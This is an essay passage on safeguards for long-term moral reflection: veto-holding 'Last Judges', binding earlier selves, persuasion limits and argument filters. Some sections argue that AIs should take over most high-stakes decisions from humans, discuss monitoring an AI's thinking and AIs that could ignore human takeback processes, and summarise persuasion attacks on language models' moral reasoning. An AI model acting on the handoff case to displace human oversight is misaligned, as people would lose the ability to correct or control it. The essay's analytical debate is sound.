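Designs also differ in what the judge sees. If she sees only the conclusion, nobody can mislead her with a clever argument, but a plan to abolish predation may look mad without the reasons for it. A summary gives her some of the reasons but makes her depend on whoever wrote it. Reading the full reasoning could take her as long as the reflection took.

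Finally, the judge might be able to block a conclusion for good, delay it for ten years so that others can look for mistakes, or demand a better explanation before she decides. A delay does little harm if nothing is urgent, but it achieves nothing if everyone who reconsiders the question is corrupted too. Each further explanation gives the reflecting Nadia another chance to persuade her.

Friends already apply a strict endorsement test to each other. Yudkowsky thinks that when someone has heard an argument and still disagrees, nobody should override him and claim to be following his true wishes. His reason is that people are bad at working out what others would want and too quick to interfere for someone's own good. He allows exceptions, such as parents and children, and thinks a very powerful AI calls for different precautions.

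### The Last Judge

As one of those precautions, the programmers could appoint what Yudkowsky calls a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. Before the AI begins to act on humanity's extrapolated volition, the judge would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it, but could not ask for changes. Yudkowsky thinks that stopping the AI before its final launch leaves humanity no worse off, whereas adjusting the outcome to taste would amount to taking over the world. His scheme already lets humanity's distant future selves say stop, and the Last Judge would give present people a similar power.

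He is unsure that earlier selves or unreflecting humans should have a veto. He imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to that. He expects something about even a very good future to horrify people today, because morality will have improved in ways they can't yet appreciate. A judge who vetoed whatever horrified her would therefore reject every good future as well as the bad ones.

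Yudkowsky leaves open whether a Last Judge is necessary. His general rule is to trust nothing until you have seen that it works better than you do. If an AI had shown that it was much better than its programmers at checking such systems for mistakes, a human judge might add little.

He would also allow the programmers only about three attempts, with different methods of extrapolation, if outcomes are refused. Someone who can reject outcomes until she sees one she likes influences the future, even though each answer is only yes or no. Choosing one option out of three gives the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence, and choosing one out of sixteen would give them 4 bits.

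A later proposal would have given a yes-or-no veto to the extrapolated wishes of the donors to Yudkowsky's institute, weighted by a measure such as the share of income each had donated. The judge would then also be a product of extrapolation, which creates a new problem. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a man called Steve. The designers extrapolate Steve to create a wiser judge, but they have misunderstood what kind of thing a human mind is, so the result is not really a version of him. This being knows that it did not come from a human in the intended way and feels deeply uncomfortable about interfering with anything humans have started, so it approves the launch even though it sees that the AI's goals are terrible. Steve wouldn't stop the launch either, because he doesn't understand what is wrong with the goals.

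The designers might require the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced it. The essay's counterexample is a mind called Dave, who approves of any procedure that results in Dave. The requirement favours minds like his and excludes any judge who has noticed a flaw in the procedure. If the same flaw affects the AI's goals, the excluded judge would have been the most likely to stop the launch. Asking the original Steve to approve the procedure may not help, since perhaps no human understands extrapolation well enough for approval to mean much.

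These scenarios are contrived, and the critic does not oppose having a judge. The critic compares the judge to a seatbelt, which is useful unless the driver believes it makes crashes harmless. The safeguard could also fail in a more ordinary way. A team whose judge keeps refusing might reasonably suspect a malfunction, and might switch the judge off if a rival is about to launch something worse.

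### A less informed judge who hears a summary

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes a test in which the judge answers a narrower question. The judge is a less informed version of a mind, and the institution gives it a limited but faithful summary of what the more informed version wants or how it reasons. If the judge is confident that the more informed version has broken a rule the judge never wanted broken, this is a reason to suspect value drift.

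Suppose the young Nadia believes that nobody may ever delete a conscious mind without its consent, and she learns that the older Nadia plans to delete ten thousand emulations who have refused. She only has to decide whether this is the kind of act she meant to rule out in all circumstances, not whether the older Nadia's philosophy is correct. If the older Nadia had instead decided to spend her life cataloguing mosses, the young Nadia might be baffled, but she would have no rule against it. This test should therefore let through more strange conclusions than one that allows her to reject whatever she dislikes.

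It matters who writes the summary, because the older Nadia would naturally leave out the ten thousand refusals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make the less informed version object. This makes concealment harder, but a search for the most alarming accurate summary could make almost any moral change sound appalling. A summary for a voter in 1800 might describe abolition as a policy that leads to interracial marriage. That would be accurate, and many voters would have said that abolition broke a rule they never wanted broken.

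The judge could protect herself by asking questions. Finnveden and colleagues also consider letting less informed systems question parts of the more informed system's reasoning until they understand it thoroughly. A judge who learns too little will reject real insights because they look strange to her. But once she learns enough to understand them, the same arguments may change her, for good or bad reasons, and she will no longer be agreeing as her unchanged self.

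Digital minds may allow a partial solution. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a supervisor could watch selected parts of another system's thinking, chosen so that she would notice a large change in its goals without learning the cause. Many separate systems could also each examine a small part of its mind. A supervisor might then see that Nadia had stopped caring about consent without hearing the argument that persuaded her. But the supervisor still wouldn't know whether the argument was good, and somebody would have to hear it to find out.

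### How a strict judge can let more corruption through

Suppose half of all runs end in corruption, the judge accepts 10 per cent of corrupted results, and the organisers keep starting new runs until she accepts one. In 1,000 runs, about 500 results would be corrupted, and she would accept about 50 of them. If she also accepts 80 per cent of the 500 sound results, about 50 of the 450 results she accepts, or 11 per cent, are corrupted. But if sound results look so strange to her that she accepts only 20 per cent of them, about 50 of the 150 results she accepts, or 33 per cent, are corrupted.

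The table extends the example. The judge catches the same share of corrupted results in every row.

| Sound results accepted | Accepted results that are corrupted | Average number of runs needed | Chance of an acceptance within three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 2.2 | 83% |
| 50% | 17% | 3.3 | 66% |
| 20% | 33% | 6.7 | 39% |
| 10% | 50% | 10 | 27% |
| 5% | 67% | 13.3 | 21% |

In the fourth row, the veto doesn't help, because picking a run at random would also give a 50 per cent chance of corruption. In the last row it does harm, which could happen if corrupted results tended to confirm the judge's existing beliefs while sound ones challenged them.

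The harm comes from repeating the runs. If the organisers hold only one run and change nothing when the judge refuses, the chance that they act on a corrupted result is 5 per cent in every row. A stricter judge then only lowers the chance that they act on a sound result, from 40 per cent in the first row to 2.5 per cent in the last. A limit like Yudkowsky's three attempts is a compromise between the two arrangements.

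Telling the judge more doesn't always help. Suppose she hears the full reasoning behind every result. She now accepts 95 per cent of the sound ones, but she also accepts 60 per cent of the corrupted ones, persuaded by the same arguments that misled the groups. About 39 per cent of the results she accepts are then corrupted, a larger share than when she accepted only a fifth of the sound results. These figures are invented, but they suggest that organisers should test how a judge responds to sound conclusions as well as to corrupted ones. They could test her on moral changes they are already confident about, such as the abolition of slavery, if they can find a judge who doesn't know about them.

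### Binding one's later self

Philosophers have long discussed whether a person may bind her future self. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young socialist nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks for her consent as a corrupted later self and not as her husband.

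Years later he does ask. Parfit thinks the wife might plausibly feel that this man cannot release her from her promise, because she gave it to the young man, who no longer seems to be there. She doesn't have to judge any philosophical argument to use her veto, and nobody can argue her out of it if she keeps her word. For the same reason, the veto would stop a husband who has discovered that the gift would ruin the peasants as well as one who has grown greedy. The nobleman would have done better to ask her to refuse if he wanted the land for himself, and to listen if he was still trying to help the peasants. But a greedy husband would then have a reason to claim he was trying to help them.

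In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day and enjoyed peanut-butter sandwiches, and a medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagines that, while still well, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. He would honour it. He thinks people have an interest in enjoyable experiences, but a deeper one in living the kind of life they believe in. Although Margo could still enjoy her days, she could no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so Dworkin thinks her earlier view still stood.

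Rebecca Dresser, a law professor who writes on medical ethics, disagreed. She argued in 1995 that people sign such documents without knowing what dementia will be like for them, and that the documents take away their chance to reconsider. She thought doctors and the law should give much more weight to the patient's current interests.

Dresser's objection applies to Nadia, who agreed to the veto before she knew what she would learn. Dworkin's argument gives the veto only limited support, because he gave the earlier Margo authority on the grounds that the later one had lost an ability. Someone who reflects for a century usually gains abilities, and if she and her earlier self are both competent, the usual presumption is that the more recent decision counts. The earlier Nadia could overrule the later one on Dworkin's grounds only by showing that reflection had damaged the later one's judgement,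 which is what they disagree about.

The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a further doubt about whether the earlier self can judge at all. Paul asks you to imagine having the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say it is wonderful. But you can't know what it is like until you try it, and trying it would change what you want, so your friends may love it only because they are now vampires. Paul thinks some ordinary choices, such as having a first child, have the same structure. She suggests that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like, instead of predicting how much they would enjoy it.

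A version of Nadia who has never been changed in this way has little basis for endorsing or rejecting a conclusion that rests on experiences she lacks. Following Paul's suggestion, Nadia could decide before reflecting whether she wants to find out who she would become, and then accept the result. But Gloor's candy eaters could have made the same decision, and she would probably want some protection against ending up like them.

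### Instinct as a check on reflection

An unreflecting judge can offer her gut reactions. One of Dai's critics values these reactions because they would make her balk at a theory that demands mass killing, while Dai distrusts them outside the narrow range of cases that formed them.

His example of a computer game with seemingly sentient creatures becomes harder as he adds details. May the player shut down the game if she saves it first? What if she saves it but never plans to resume it, or can't save it but could recreate the same creatures from a random seed? What if identical creatures live in other copies of the game across the galaxy, or in a second copy on the same computer? Most people have no strong intuition about whether two identical lives matter more than one, and it is hard to see what experience could have made such an intuition reliable.

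The two examples differ in how familiar the acts are, which could help in designing a veto. People have a great deal of experience of where mass killing leads, even when the theory recommending it is new, but deleting one of two identical digital creatures is unfamiliar. Organisers could give unreflecting people a veto over proposals to kill, enslave or deceive, and only a right to be consulted about the rest. This veto would have stopped the worst projects of the twentieth century if those holding it had been free to use it, but it would be less useful against unfamiliar kinds of harm.

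Instinct is least helpful when it objects only that a view sounds odd. *A principled conservative impulse*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against rejecting a view with strong principled support merely because it sounds weird, since many important moral truths sounded ridiculous to past generations. People may reasonably set some challenges aside, because nobody has time to question everything at once, but a judge with a permanent veto could rule a view out for good.

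Dai also considered protecting the judges instead of relying on untrained instinct. An AI could ultimately answer to emulated people living together in a safe, familiar and supportive environment, where nobody could manipulate them and nothing would force them to face strange situations before they were ready. Another commenter would often trust people who are in a situation more than sheltered people reasoning about it from afar. Hitchens, for example, learned about waterboarding by undergoing it. The reply was that sheltered judges could choose such experiences once they had worked out how to have them safely. The judges would then be better informed, but also increasingly unlike the unreflecting people whose reactions were supposed to be the check.

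### Conservative and open-minded judges

Gloor's contrast between conservative and open-minded reflection helps explain which conclusions an earlier self could usefully veto. A conservative reasoner already has convictions about roughly where her reflection should lead, so she can recognise some wrong turns in advance. If an open-minded reasoner's earlier self objects to a conclusion, her reflecting self can fairly reply that she had no settled view for the conclusion to contradict.

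Most people are somewhere in between, and Gloor notes that someone can be conservative about some issues and open-minded about others. Nadia might be certain that torture is wrong but have no idea how to compare a mouse's pain with a person's. She could give her earlier self a veto over conclusions about torture but not about mice. This fits the test in *AGI and Lock-in*, since her convictions are the rules she never wanted broken.

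She still has to decide how many convictions to protect. If there are moral truths to discover, she should ideally form convictions only once she can see the right answers. Gloor doubts that such truths exist. On his view, even a person who refuses to protect any conviction has formed one, because she has decided to trust the reflection procedure more than her moral intuitions. That may suit some people, but an endorsement test that protects no convictions would not defend her against a bad procedure.

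### The case for handing decisions to AIs

Some writers think a human veto would do more harm than good. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a personal guest post for Forethought's newsletter, argues that AIs whose values change in response to moral argument should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. It compares a human veto over those decisions to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, on the grounds that when a wiser judge and a less wise one disagree, the wiser one is usually right.

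Bentham's Bulldog argues that it would not be enough for humans to take the AIs' advice while keeping the final say. Past societies would have avoided some of their worst errors if they had consulted an AI, but they would have ignored advice they found too strange or inconvenient. People correct the errors they are least opposed to correcting, so the remaining errors tend to be those on which they would most resist advice. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. If an AI showed that the suffering of wild animals or digital minds mattered enormously, voters might not care. Human judges might also be too slow when technology is changing quickly.

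Under the proposal, most decisions should pass to AIs only after there is strong evidence that they have no hidden aims, either from consistently good behaviour when they could have misbehaved or from direct study of their internal workings. They should be good at philosophy, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and have no wish to lock in their current values. They should also be far more intelligent than people and have already done well with smaller decisions, such as running a company. There should also be a period in which humans make decisions in consultation with them. To prevent one company from building an AI that serves its own interests, governments could require the leading AIs from several developers to agree on a plan.

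The chess comparison is weaker than it looks because there is no comparable record of success on moral questions. A beginner who can't follow Carlsen's moves can still see that he wins, since everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans, and designing benchmarks to test it. Those philosophers would face the same difficulty as the less informed Nadia, since they might mark down an AI for its best insights or be persuaded by its worst arguments. A handoff therefore still relies on human endorsement, but people would endorse the thinker once, beforehand, instead of endorsing each of its conclusions.

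That could be an improvement, because people are often better at recognising careful reasoning than at accepting where it leads. But it also makes a lot depend on one decision. An AI might behave well in every test and still have values that go wrong later, in situations the tests didn't include. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a handoff should wait until people are sure they have solved the problem of giving AIs the right aims, and expects that within 500 years we will either know this or be dead. This covers an AI that would seize power and kill everyone, but not one that governs peacefully while its values slowly deteriorate, which is the kind of failure that writers on long reflection worry about.

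Critics may object that a handoff would take away people's say in their own future. One reply is that most future minds will probably be digital, so keeping humans in charge could exclude far more beings than it protects. One peaceful form of handoff would give these minds political rights and let them become the majority. Bentham's Bulldog adds that the value of democracy may lie in the quality of its decisions. That view is controversial. People who reject it could accept that digital minds deserve votes without accepting that designers may choose the values of nearly all the voters.

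People might also hate what the AIs decide. Bentham's Bulldog answers that human values will change beyond recognition over long periods anyway unless someone locks them in, so an alien future isn't a drawback specific to handing decisions to AIs. But someone could reasonably prefer changes that her descendants chose for themselves over changes that AIs chose. A possible compromise would leave humans in full control of the solar system, with a large share of resources, while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Many people might accept this, since they care little about distant galaxies as long as no one is tortured there.

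The strongest reason for keeping a human veto is that people can give it up later, but may not be able to get it back. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that human control is the less risky starting point, because humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. Still, people who had handed control to AIs could reverse that decision only if the AIs let them. Bentham's Bulldog would therefore like any early handoff to include a legal process, like a constitutional convention, through which humans could take back control. The AIs would have to keep respecting that process long after they could ignore it, and the humans would have to judge from the outside whether the AIs had become corrupted or had learned something.

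## Restricting persuasion and exposure to dangerous arguments

An earlier self with a veto can be misled by the same arguments as the later self she is judging. Another safeguard is to control which arguments reach people, or how others may present them. Organisers could forbid some methods of persuasion, make speakers say who they are, or keep dangerous material away from people who aren't ready for it. Any of these rules could also block something people need to hear.

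### How an argument can persuade without being good

A good argument gives people reasons to think its conclusion is true, but people also change their minds because a speaker is charming, they are tired, or they have fallen in love with the hero of a novel. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor imagines a story like *Atlas Shrugged*, Ayn Rand's novel in praise of self-interest, that wins over most of its readers. He suggests that a sequence of experiences can also work like an argument. He uses the example of an irresistible candy from the Narnia stories, in which a boy betrays his family for enchanted Turkish delight.

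The candy comes with no premises that anyone could dispute. Someone who gives up honesty to get more of it has excellent evidence that it tastes wonderful, but it is hard to see how this could be evidence that honesty no longer matters. This suggests a rough test for any persuasive experience, which is whether it bears on the belief that changed. The test won't settle every case, because someone who thinks only pleasure matters could reply that she learned from the candy how much pleasure is possible.

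### Searching for the most persuasive argument

Few people would meet a trick argument by chance. Suppose one argument in a million convinces 99 per cent of people whatever its merits, while the best honest arguments convince 80 per cent. Someone who reads a hundred arguments at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting a trick. If she asks an AI adviser to search ten million arguments and show her the most persuasive one, the chance is over 99.99 per cent, because the search will almost certainly include a trick, which will rank first.

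The adviser doesn't have to be hostile. Gloor gives the example of a person who asks for arguments that persuade many people, which sounds like a sensible way to find good arguments.

She would be much safer if she asked for any reasonably persuasive argument instead of the most persuasive one. Suppose 10,000 honest arguments and ten tricks would each convince at least 60 per cent of people. An adviser who picks at random from these has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a trick. Armstrong's idea of choosing a candidate just above a threshold, instead of the top scorer, works for the same reason. Both methods make her own search less likely to turn up a trick, but they don't stop a manipulator from picking one on purpose.

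### How persuasive AI systems already are

AI systems can already persuade better than skilled people in at least one setting, though nobody has found an argument as powerful as the candy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, online participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

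The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with a neutral chat | Further points by which AI beat them |
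|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence.

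The AI's advantage seems to have come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied.

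Most of the effect wore off within five to ten months. Among the 2,782 people who rated their opinions again at that point, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

These results are hard to extend to a long reflection. The participants talked to a stranger about policy, with nobody arguing the other side. People reflecting for centuries would have opponents to listen to, time to check facts and perhaps AI advisers of their own. But they would also face persuaders for much longer, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate. The persuaders also all argued for the same ten positions, so the experiments didn't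 test whether the AI could have moved people just as far in the opposite direction. If it could have, its success had little to do with the merits of those positions.

### Whether consistent reasoning resists persuasion

Some minds may be easier to persuade than others. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had language models judge moral scenarios in four steps. Another model scored how much each step drew on each of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics of duty. Some reasoning relied mainly on one theory throughout, and some moved between theories.

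The researchers then took 20 consistent and 20 drifting pieces of reasoning from two models and tried to change the verdict in three ways, by reframing the case around its consequences, appealing to authority, and manipulating emotions. These attacks succeeded 88.3 per cent of the time against drifting reasoning and 68.3 per cent against consistent reasoning. Most of the difference came from arguments about consequences, which succeeded 80 per cent of the time against drifting reasoning and 40 per cent against consistent reasoning. Appeals to authority worked nearly every time against both.

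The study was small, since its 120 attacks used only 40 pieces of reasoning, and partial revisions could count as changes. The researchers also didn't check whether the changes were mistakes, and a model that gives up a bad verdict after being told its consequences has arguably improved.

However, Huang and colleagues also have evidence against committing to one moral theory before reflecting. In a separate experiment with six other models, the models that reasoned in steps gave the expected answer 60.8 per cent of the time when they could mix theories, but only 53.4 per cent when they had to use one. Sticking to a single theory might therefore make a mind harder to mislead but also less often right. These experiments involved nothing like a long reflection, since a model that changes its answer about one scenario hasn't spent years forming a view.

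### Banning optimised persuasion

The most direct restriction would limit how people find arguments, whatever those arguments conclude. Nadia could argue for redesigning wild habitats as forcefully as she liked, but she could not test a thousand versions of her case on copies of her audience and publish the one that won the most converts. Nor could she train an AI system on records of what had changed people's minds.

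The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the persuasion experiments, already has a policy that partly serves this purpose. It doesn't allow researchers to share transcripts with outsiders, because many contain personal data and because someone could train persuasive systems on transcripts labeled with how much each person's views changed. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example conversations and the measurements they took from the rest. Other researchers can therefore check the statistics but can't read most of the conversations.

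A general ban would need to allow teaching, since teachers also try several explanations and keep those that work. But a good teacher has succeeded when her pupil understands an argument, even if the pupil still rejects it. The rule could therefore allow people to optimise for understanding but not for agreement. However, a manipulator would claim to be teaching, and might sincerely believe that anyone who disagreed with him hadn't understood.

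A ban would not stop bad arguments that nobody had optimised. It would favour gifted speakers and people who already have an audience. Small groups would lose a cheap way to compete with them, a possible benefit of persuasive AI that Hackenburg and colleagues identify. Anyone who broke the ban in secret would have a large advantage. If the rules allowed some persuasive systems, the companies that built them could bias every debate by choosing which positions the systems argued for, even if everyone had equal access.

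Organisers could instead limit how much a persuader may say and how fast. In the experiment, such a limit removed the AI's lead, but the AI still persuaded people about as much as the coached debaters did. Limits like this would also slow down accurate information. A limit on speed would matter less over a century, because a slow persuader could still make as many claims as a fast one makes in a day.

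### Disclosing who is arguing and why

A milder rule would let people say anything, provided they disclosed who they were, who paid them and how they had chosen their argument. The last disclosure may be the most useful, because someone who learns that an argument was the most persuasive of ten million has good reason to distrust it. Learning only that an AI wrote it might not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Disclosure would also do nothing for someone who had already been exposed to a dangerous argument.

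Requiring disclosure doesn't block any argument, so in principle it wouldn't prevent any moral learning. It mainly helps listeners who have the time and knowledge to act on what they are told. It also favours speakers with good reputations and exposes those whose opinions are dangerous to hold. Spinoza published his defence of free thought anonymously in 1670, and might not have published it if he had been required to sign it. Organisers could require speakers to disclose their methods but not their names, though listeners would then find it harder to catch someone who lied about their methods.

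### Waiting until a mind is ready

Staged exposure would let people eventually reach every argument, but it would restrict the order and timing. Nadia, for example, might have studied how historians select evidence before opening the dishonest book that made her a fanatic. She could then have read the book alongside the best replies, with a friend watching for signs of trouble. Dai's sheltered emulations would follow a similar rule.

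Hitchens's case shows what such a rule should allow. In 2008 he arranged for military veterans to waterboard him, after agreeing on a signal to stop. He gave it within seconds. One writer found his change of mind puzzling, because Hitchens must already have known that waterboarding was very unpleasant if he saw a point in using it on prisoners. The experience was as overwhelming as the candy, but it was evidence about the practice he changed his mind about. A rule that required preparation and a way to stop would have let him learn from it.

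Sheltered people might still avoid such lessons. A comfortable emulation who can choose her experiences has a selfish reason never to be waterboarded, even if she is helping to decide what interrogators may do to others.

It is also unclear who should decide that someone is ready. If Nadia decides for herself, she has to rely on a description of the material. If other people decide, they gain power over what she can think about. One researcher suggested to Dai that AI systems could learn from highly trained human supervisors how to judge whether humanity was ready for a new technology. Dai asked whether so much power might corrupt the supervisors, and doubted that any training would reliably prevent it. The researcher agreed that this could be a problem but wasn't sure it ruled out the idea.

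Supervisors of arguments would be tempted to suppress criticism of themselves. They could always say that people weren't ready for it, and treat any complaint as proof. Published requirements would help, as would a date after which anyone could read the material without the supervisors' approval. But if the material really was as dangerous as the candy, the date would only postpone the harm.

### Exposing a few copies first

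The organisers of the reflection could test an argument on digital minds before most people encountered it. They might show it to 100 copies of one mind and keep another 100 unexposed for comparison. If the exposed copies still seemed well after a year, the organisers would release the argument to everyone.

A trial that found no harm would still leave some risk. If an argument corrupted 3 per cent of readers, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that none of 100 readers showed any harm. If the argument were then released to ten million people, it would corrupt about 300,000. A trial with 100 different people would be much more informative than one with copies of Nadia, because the copies share her weaknesses.

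The timing of the check also matters. In the persuasion experiments, testing people on the day of the conversation would have greatly overstated the lasting change in their opinions. Other effects might grow slowly and not show up for decades.

The organisers would also need to distinguish harm from learning. If 100 slave owners read a sound argument for abolition, many of them should change their minds. To check, the organisers could have the same persuader argue the opposite case to a second group. If each group ends up believing whatever it heard, the change is probably due mostly to the persuader's skill. If only one case convinces people, it may be the better one, though people may also be biased towards it.

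A trial gives power to whoever interprets its results. It also puts the first readers at risk for everyone else's benefit, so they would need to consent, and the organisers would owe them care if they came to harm.

### Filtering out known dangers

Once a trial had shown that an argument was harmful, the organisers could have an AI system screen everything before people read it and remove any copies of the argument. The filter would miss paraphrases if it matched only the exact words, but if it detected the underlying idea, it would also remove honest discussion of the argument, including refutations.

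Even an accurate filter would block mostly harmless arguments if harmful ones were rare. Suppose one argument in 10,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 99 per cent of harmful arguments while wrongly blocking 1 per cent of the others. Out of a million arguments, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. About 99 per cent of the blocked arguments would therefore be harmless, but most people could not discover this because they could not read them.

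The people who run the filter could also use it to protect their own position. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden et al.) lists some signs that an input has made an institution's artificial minds behave badly. One sign is thinking that shows doubt about the institution's original principles, but a long reflection can't get far without such doubt.

The filter could even determine which values the institution ends up with. Finnveden and colleagues think all institutions willing to pursue philosophy wherever it led might eventually behave in much the same way. If so, only institutions that refused to investigate some questions could keep different values indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues hope such refusals would be rare.

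Gloor mentions an even tighter arrangement, in which a person never encounters an open-ended argument. A superintelligent adviser writes a series of yes-or-no questions in advance, and each set of answers leads to a type of values, as in a personality quiz. The designer could make sure that no path ended in fanaticism. Gloor would not want to reflect this way, because he would understand too little to control the outcome, and the adviser who wrote the questions would have most of the control.

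Some of the power to decide what gets blocked could be shared. Reviewers from rival schools of thought could examine what the filter had blocked, and the organisers could publish a one-line description of each item so that people could at least ask about it. Competing groups could also run their own filters and let people choose between them, though many would probably choose a filter that blocked anything that challenged their views.

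### Mill's case for hearing the other side

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) remains the best-known case against all such filters. Mill argued that people who silence an opinion assume they cannot be wrong, when the opinion may be true or may contain part of the truth. Even if the silenced opinion is entirely false, people who never have to defend their own view come to hold it as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it. He thought they should hear objections from someone who actually believes them, since a teacher's summary would leave out what makes them convincing. This argument also counts against giving Nadia a dangerous book only after someone has refuted it for her.

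Mill discusses an arrangement much like trial exposure. The Catholic Church of his day let trusted clergy read heretical books so that they could answer them, while ordinary believers needed special permission, which was hard to get. Mill observed that this gave the clergy a better education than everyone else but no more freedom, because they still had to reach the approved conclusion. The same complaint would apply to a panel that reads dangerous arguments on humanity's behalf, unless its members could report that an argument was right.

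Mill thought that whether people should be free to say something depends partly on the setting. In his example, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish a man who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. That leaves room for rules about timing and method, such as staged exposure or a ban on optimised persuasion. Mill also wasn't writing about people who could test ten million arguments on copies of their audience before speaking. His case seems stronger against rules that permanently remove an idea than against rules about how people may spread it.

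Permanent filters could also stop suppressed truths from re-emerging. Mill thought it sentimental to suppose that truth always defeats persecution, since authorities had often stamped out true opinions. The advantage of a true opinion, he argued, was that people would keep rediscovering it over the ages until it appeared at a time when it could survive. A filter that recognised the opinion would block it each time it came back, possibly for thousands of years during a long reflection.

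### People who are certain of their values

Restrictions on persuasion don't protect everyone equally. Dai points out that someone who feels sure of her values can tell her AI to block any message that might change them. She loses nothing by her own standards, because she sees no need for further moral development. Someone who is uncertain about her values can't do this, because she needs to hear some of the messages that might change them.

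Differences in how willing groups are to hear outside arguments could decide whose values survive. Suppose half of humanity blocks all outside arguments and the other half listens to everyone. If the closed group converts 10 per cent of the remaining listeners each century, and nobody moves the other way, the listeners will fall from 50 per cent of humanity to about 17 per cent after ten centuries. This would happen even if the listeners had much better arguments, because nobody in the closed group would ever hear them.

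An AI trying to protect an uncertain person would face choices that it couldn't settle without consulting her, and explaining them might change her values in ways she wouldn't want. A very cautious AI would do nothing or settle for poor but safe options, while a less cautious one might corrupt her despite trying hard to avoid it.

A person could try to become more certain of her convictions. But a commenter on Gloor's post says he can't see how to keep a conviction after hearing a persuasive argument against it, except by fixing the belief in place or refusing to listen. He calls this "a dangerous hack" that could damage all his other beliefs. Gloor replies that a conviction doesn't have to be so rigid. Someone can be very confident that she won't change her mind while staying open to the unlikely case that she does, through a process she endorses. She could therefore block methods of persuasion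 she distrusts without blocking any conclusion. But she would have to know which methods to distrust, and she might not recognize an unfamiliar one as manipulation.

If persuasion became strong enough, even open-minded people might have to stop listening to strangers. A commenter on Christiano's essay worries that small communities whose members trust each other could go on deliberating, but mistrust would keep them from sharing what they learned.

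Dai admits that he might be willing to manipulate people whose values are very probably wrong, such as someone who wants only to maximise the glory of his god, especially if they were trying to manipulate him. But he thinks that not caring whether one's values become corrupted is probably a mistake, and that helping other people's AIs to prevent or correct such corruption would benefit everyone. The people most confident in their values may already have told their AIs to refuse this help.

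## Separating reflection from competition

Rules against manipulation are hard to enforce while people can gain power by breaking them. Another safeguard is to separate reflection from the struggle for power, which Christiano proposed in 2021 as "decoupling deliberation from competition". He uses "competition" for activities such as making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars, and "deliberation" for working out what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements.

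Competition changes the people competing. A country at war comes to value whatever helps it win, and it may hand decisions to the first AI system available, even if nobody trusts that system's judgement. Christiano expects competition to become faster and more complicated over the next century as AI systems take it over. He fears that people could end up with the values that best helped them win instead of the ones they would have chosen.

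### Pausing and decoupling

If Alice and Bob, the pair in Christiano's example, were rivals, they could pause their competition until they had worked out what they want. They would have to stop both fighting and any economic development that might give one of them an advantage, because Bob could otherwise use a ceasefire to build factories that would let him win later. Christiano doesn't dismiss this idea, but he thinks it is uncertain and distant enough that people need a stopgap.

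If they decouple instead, they keep competing but try to stop the competition from affecting their conclusions. Without AI, they could do this only partly, by fighting first and thinking later. After twenty years of war, Alice would be a different person, and any children she left the thinking to would be different people too.

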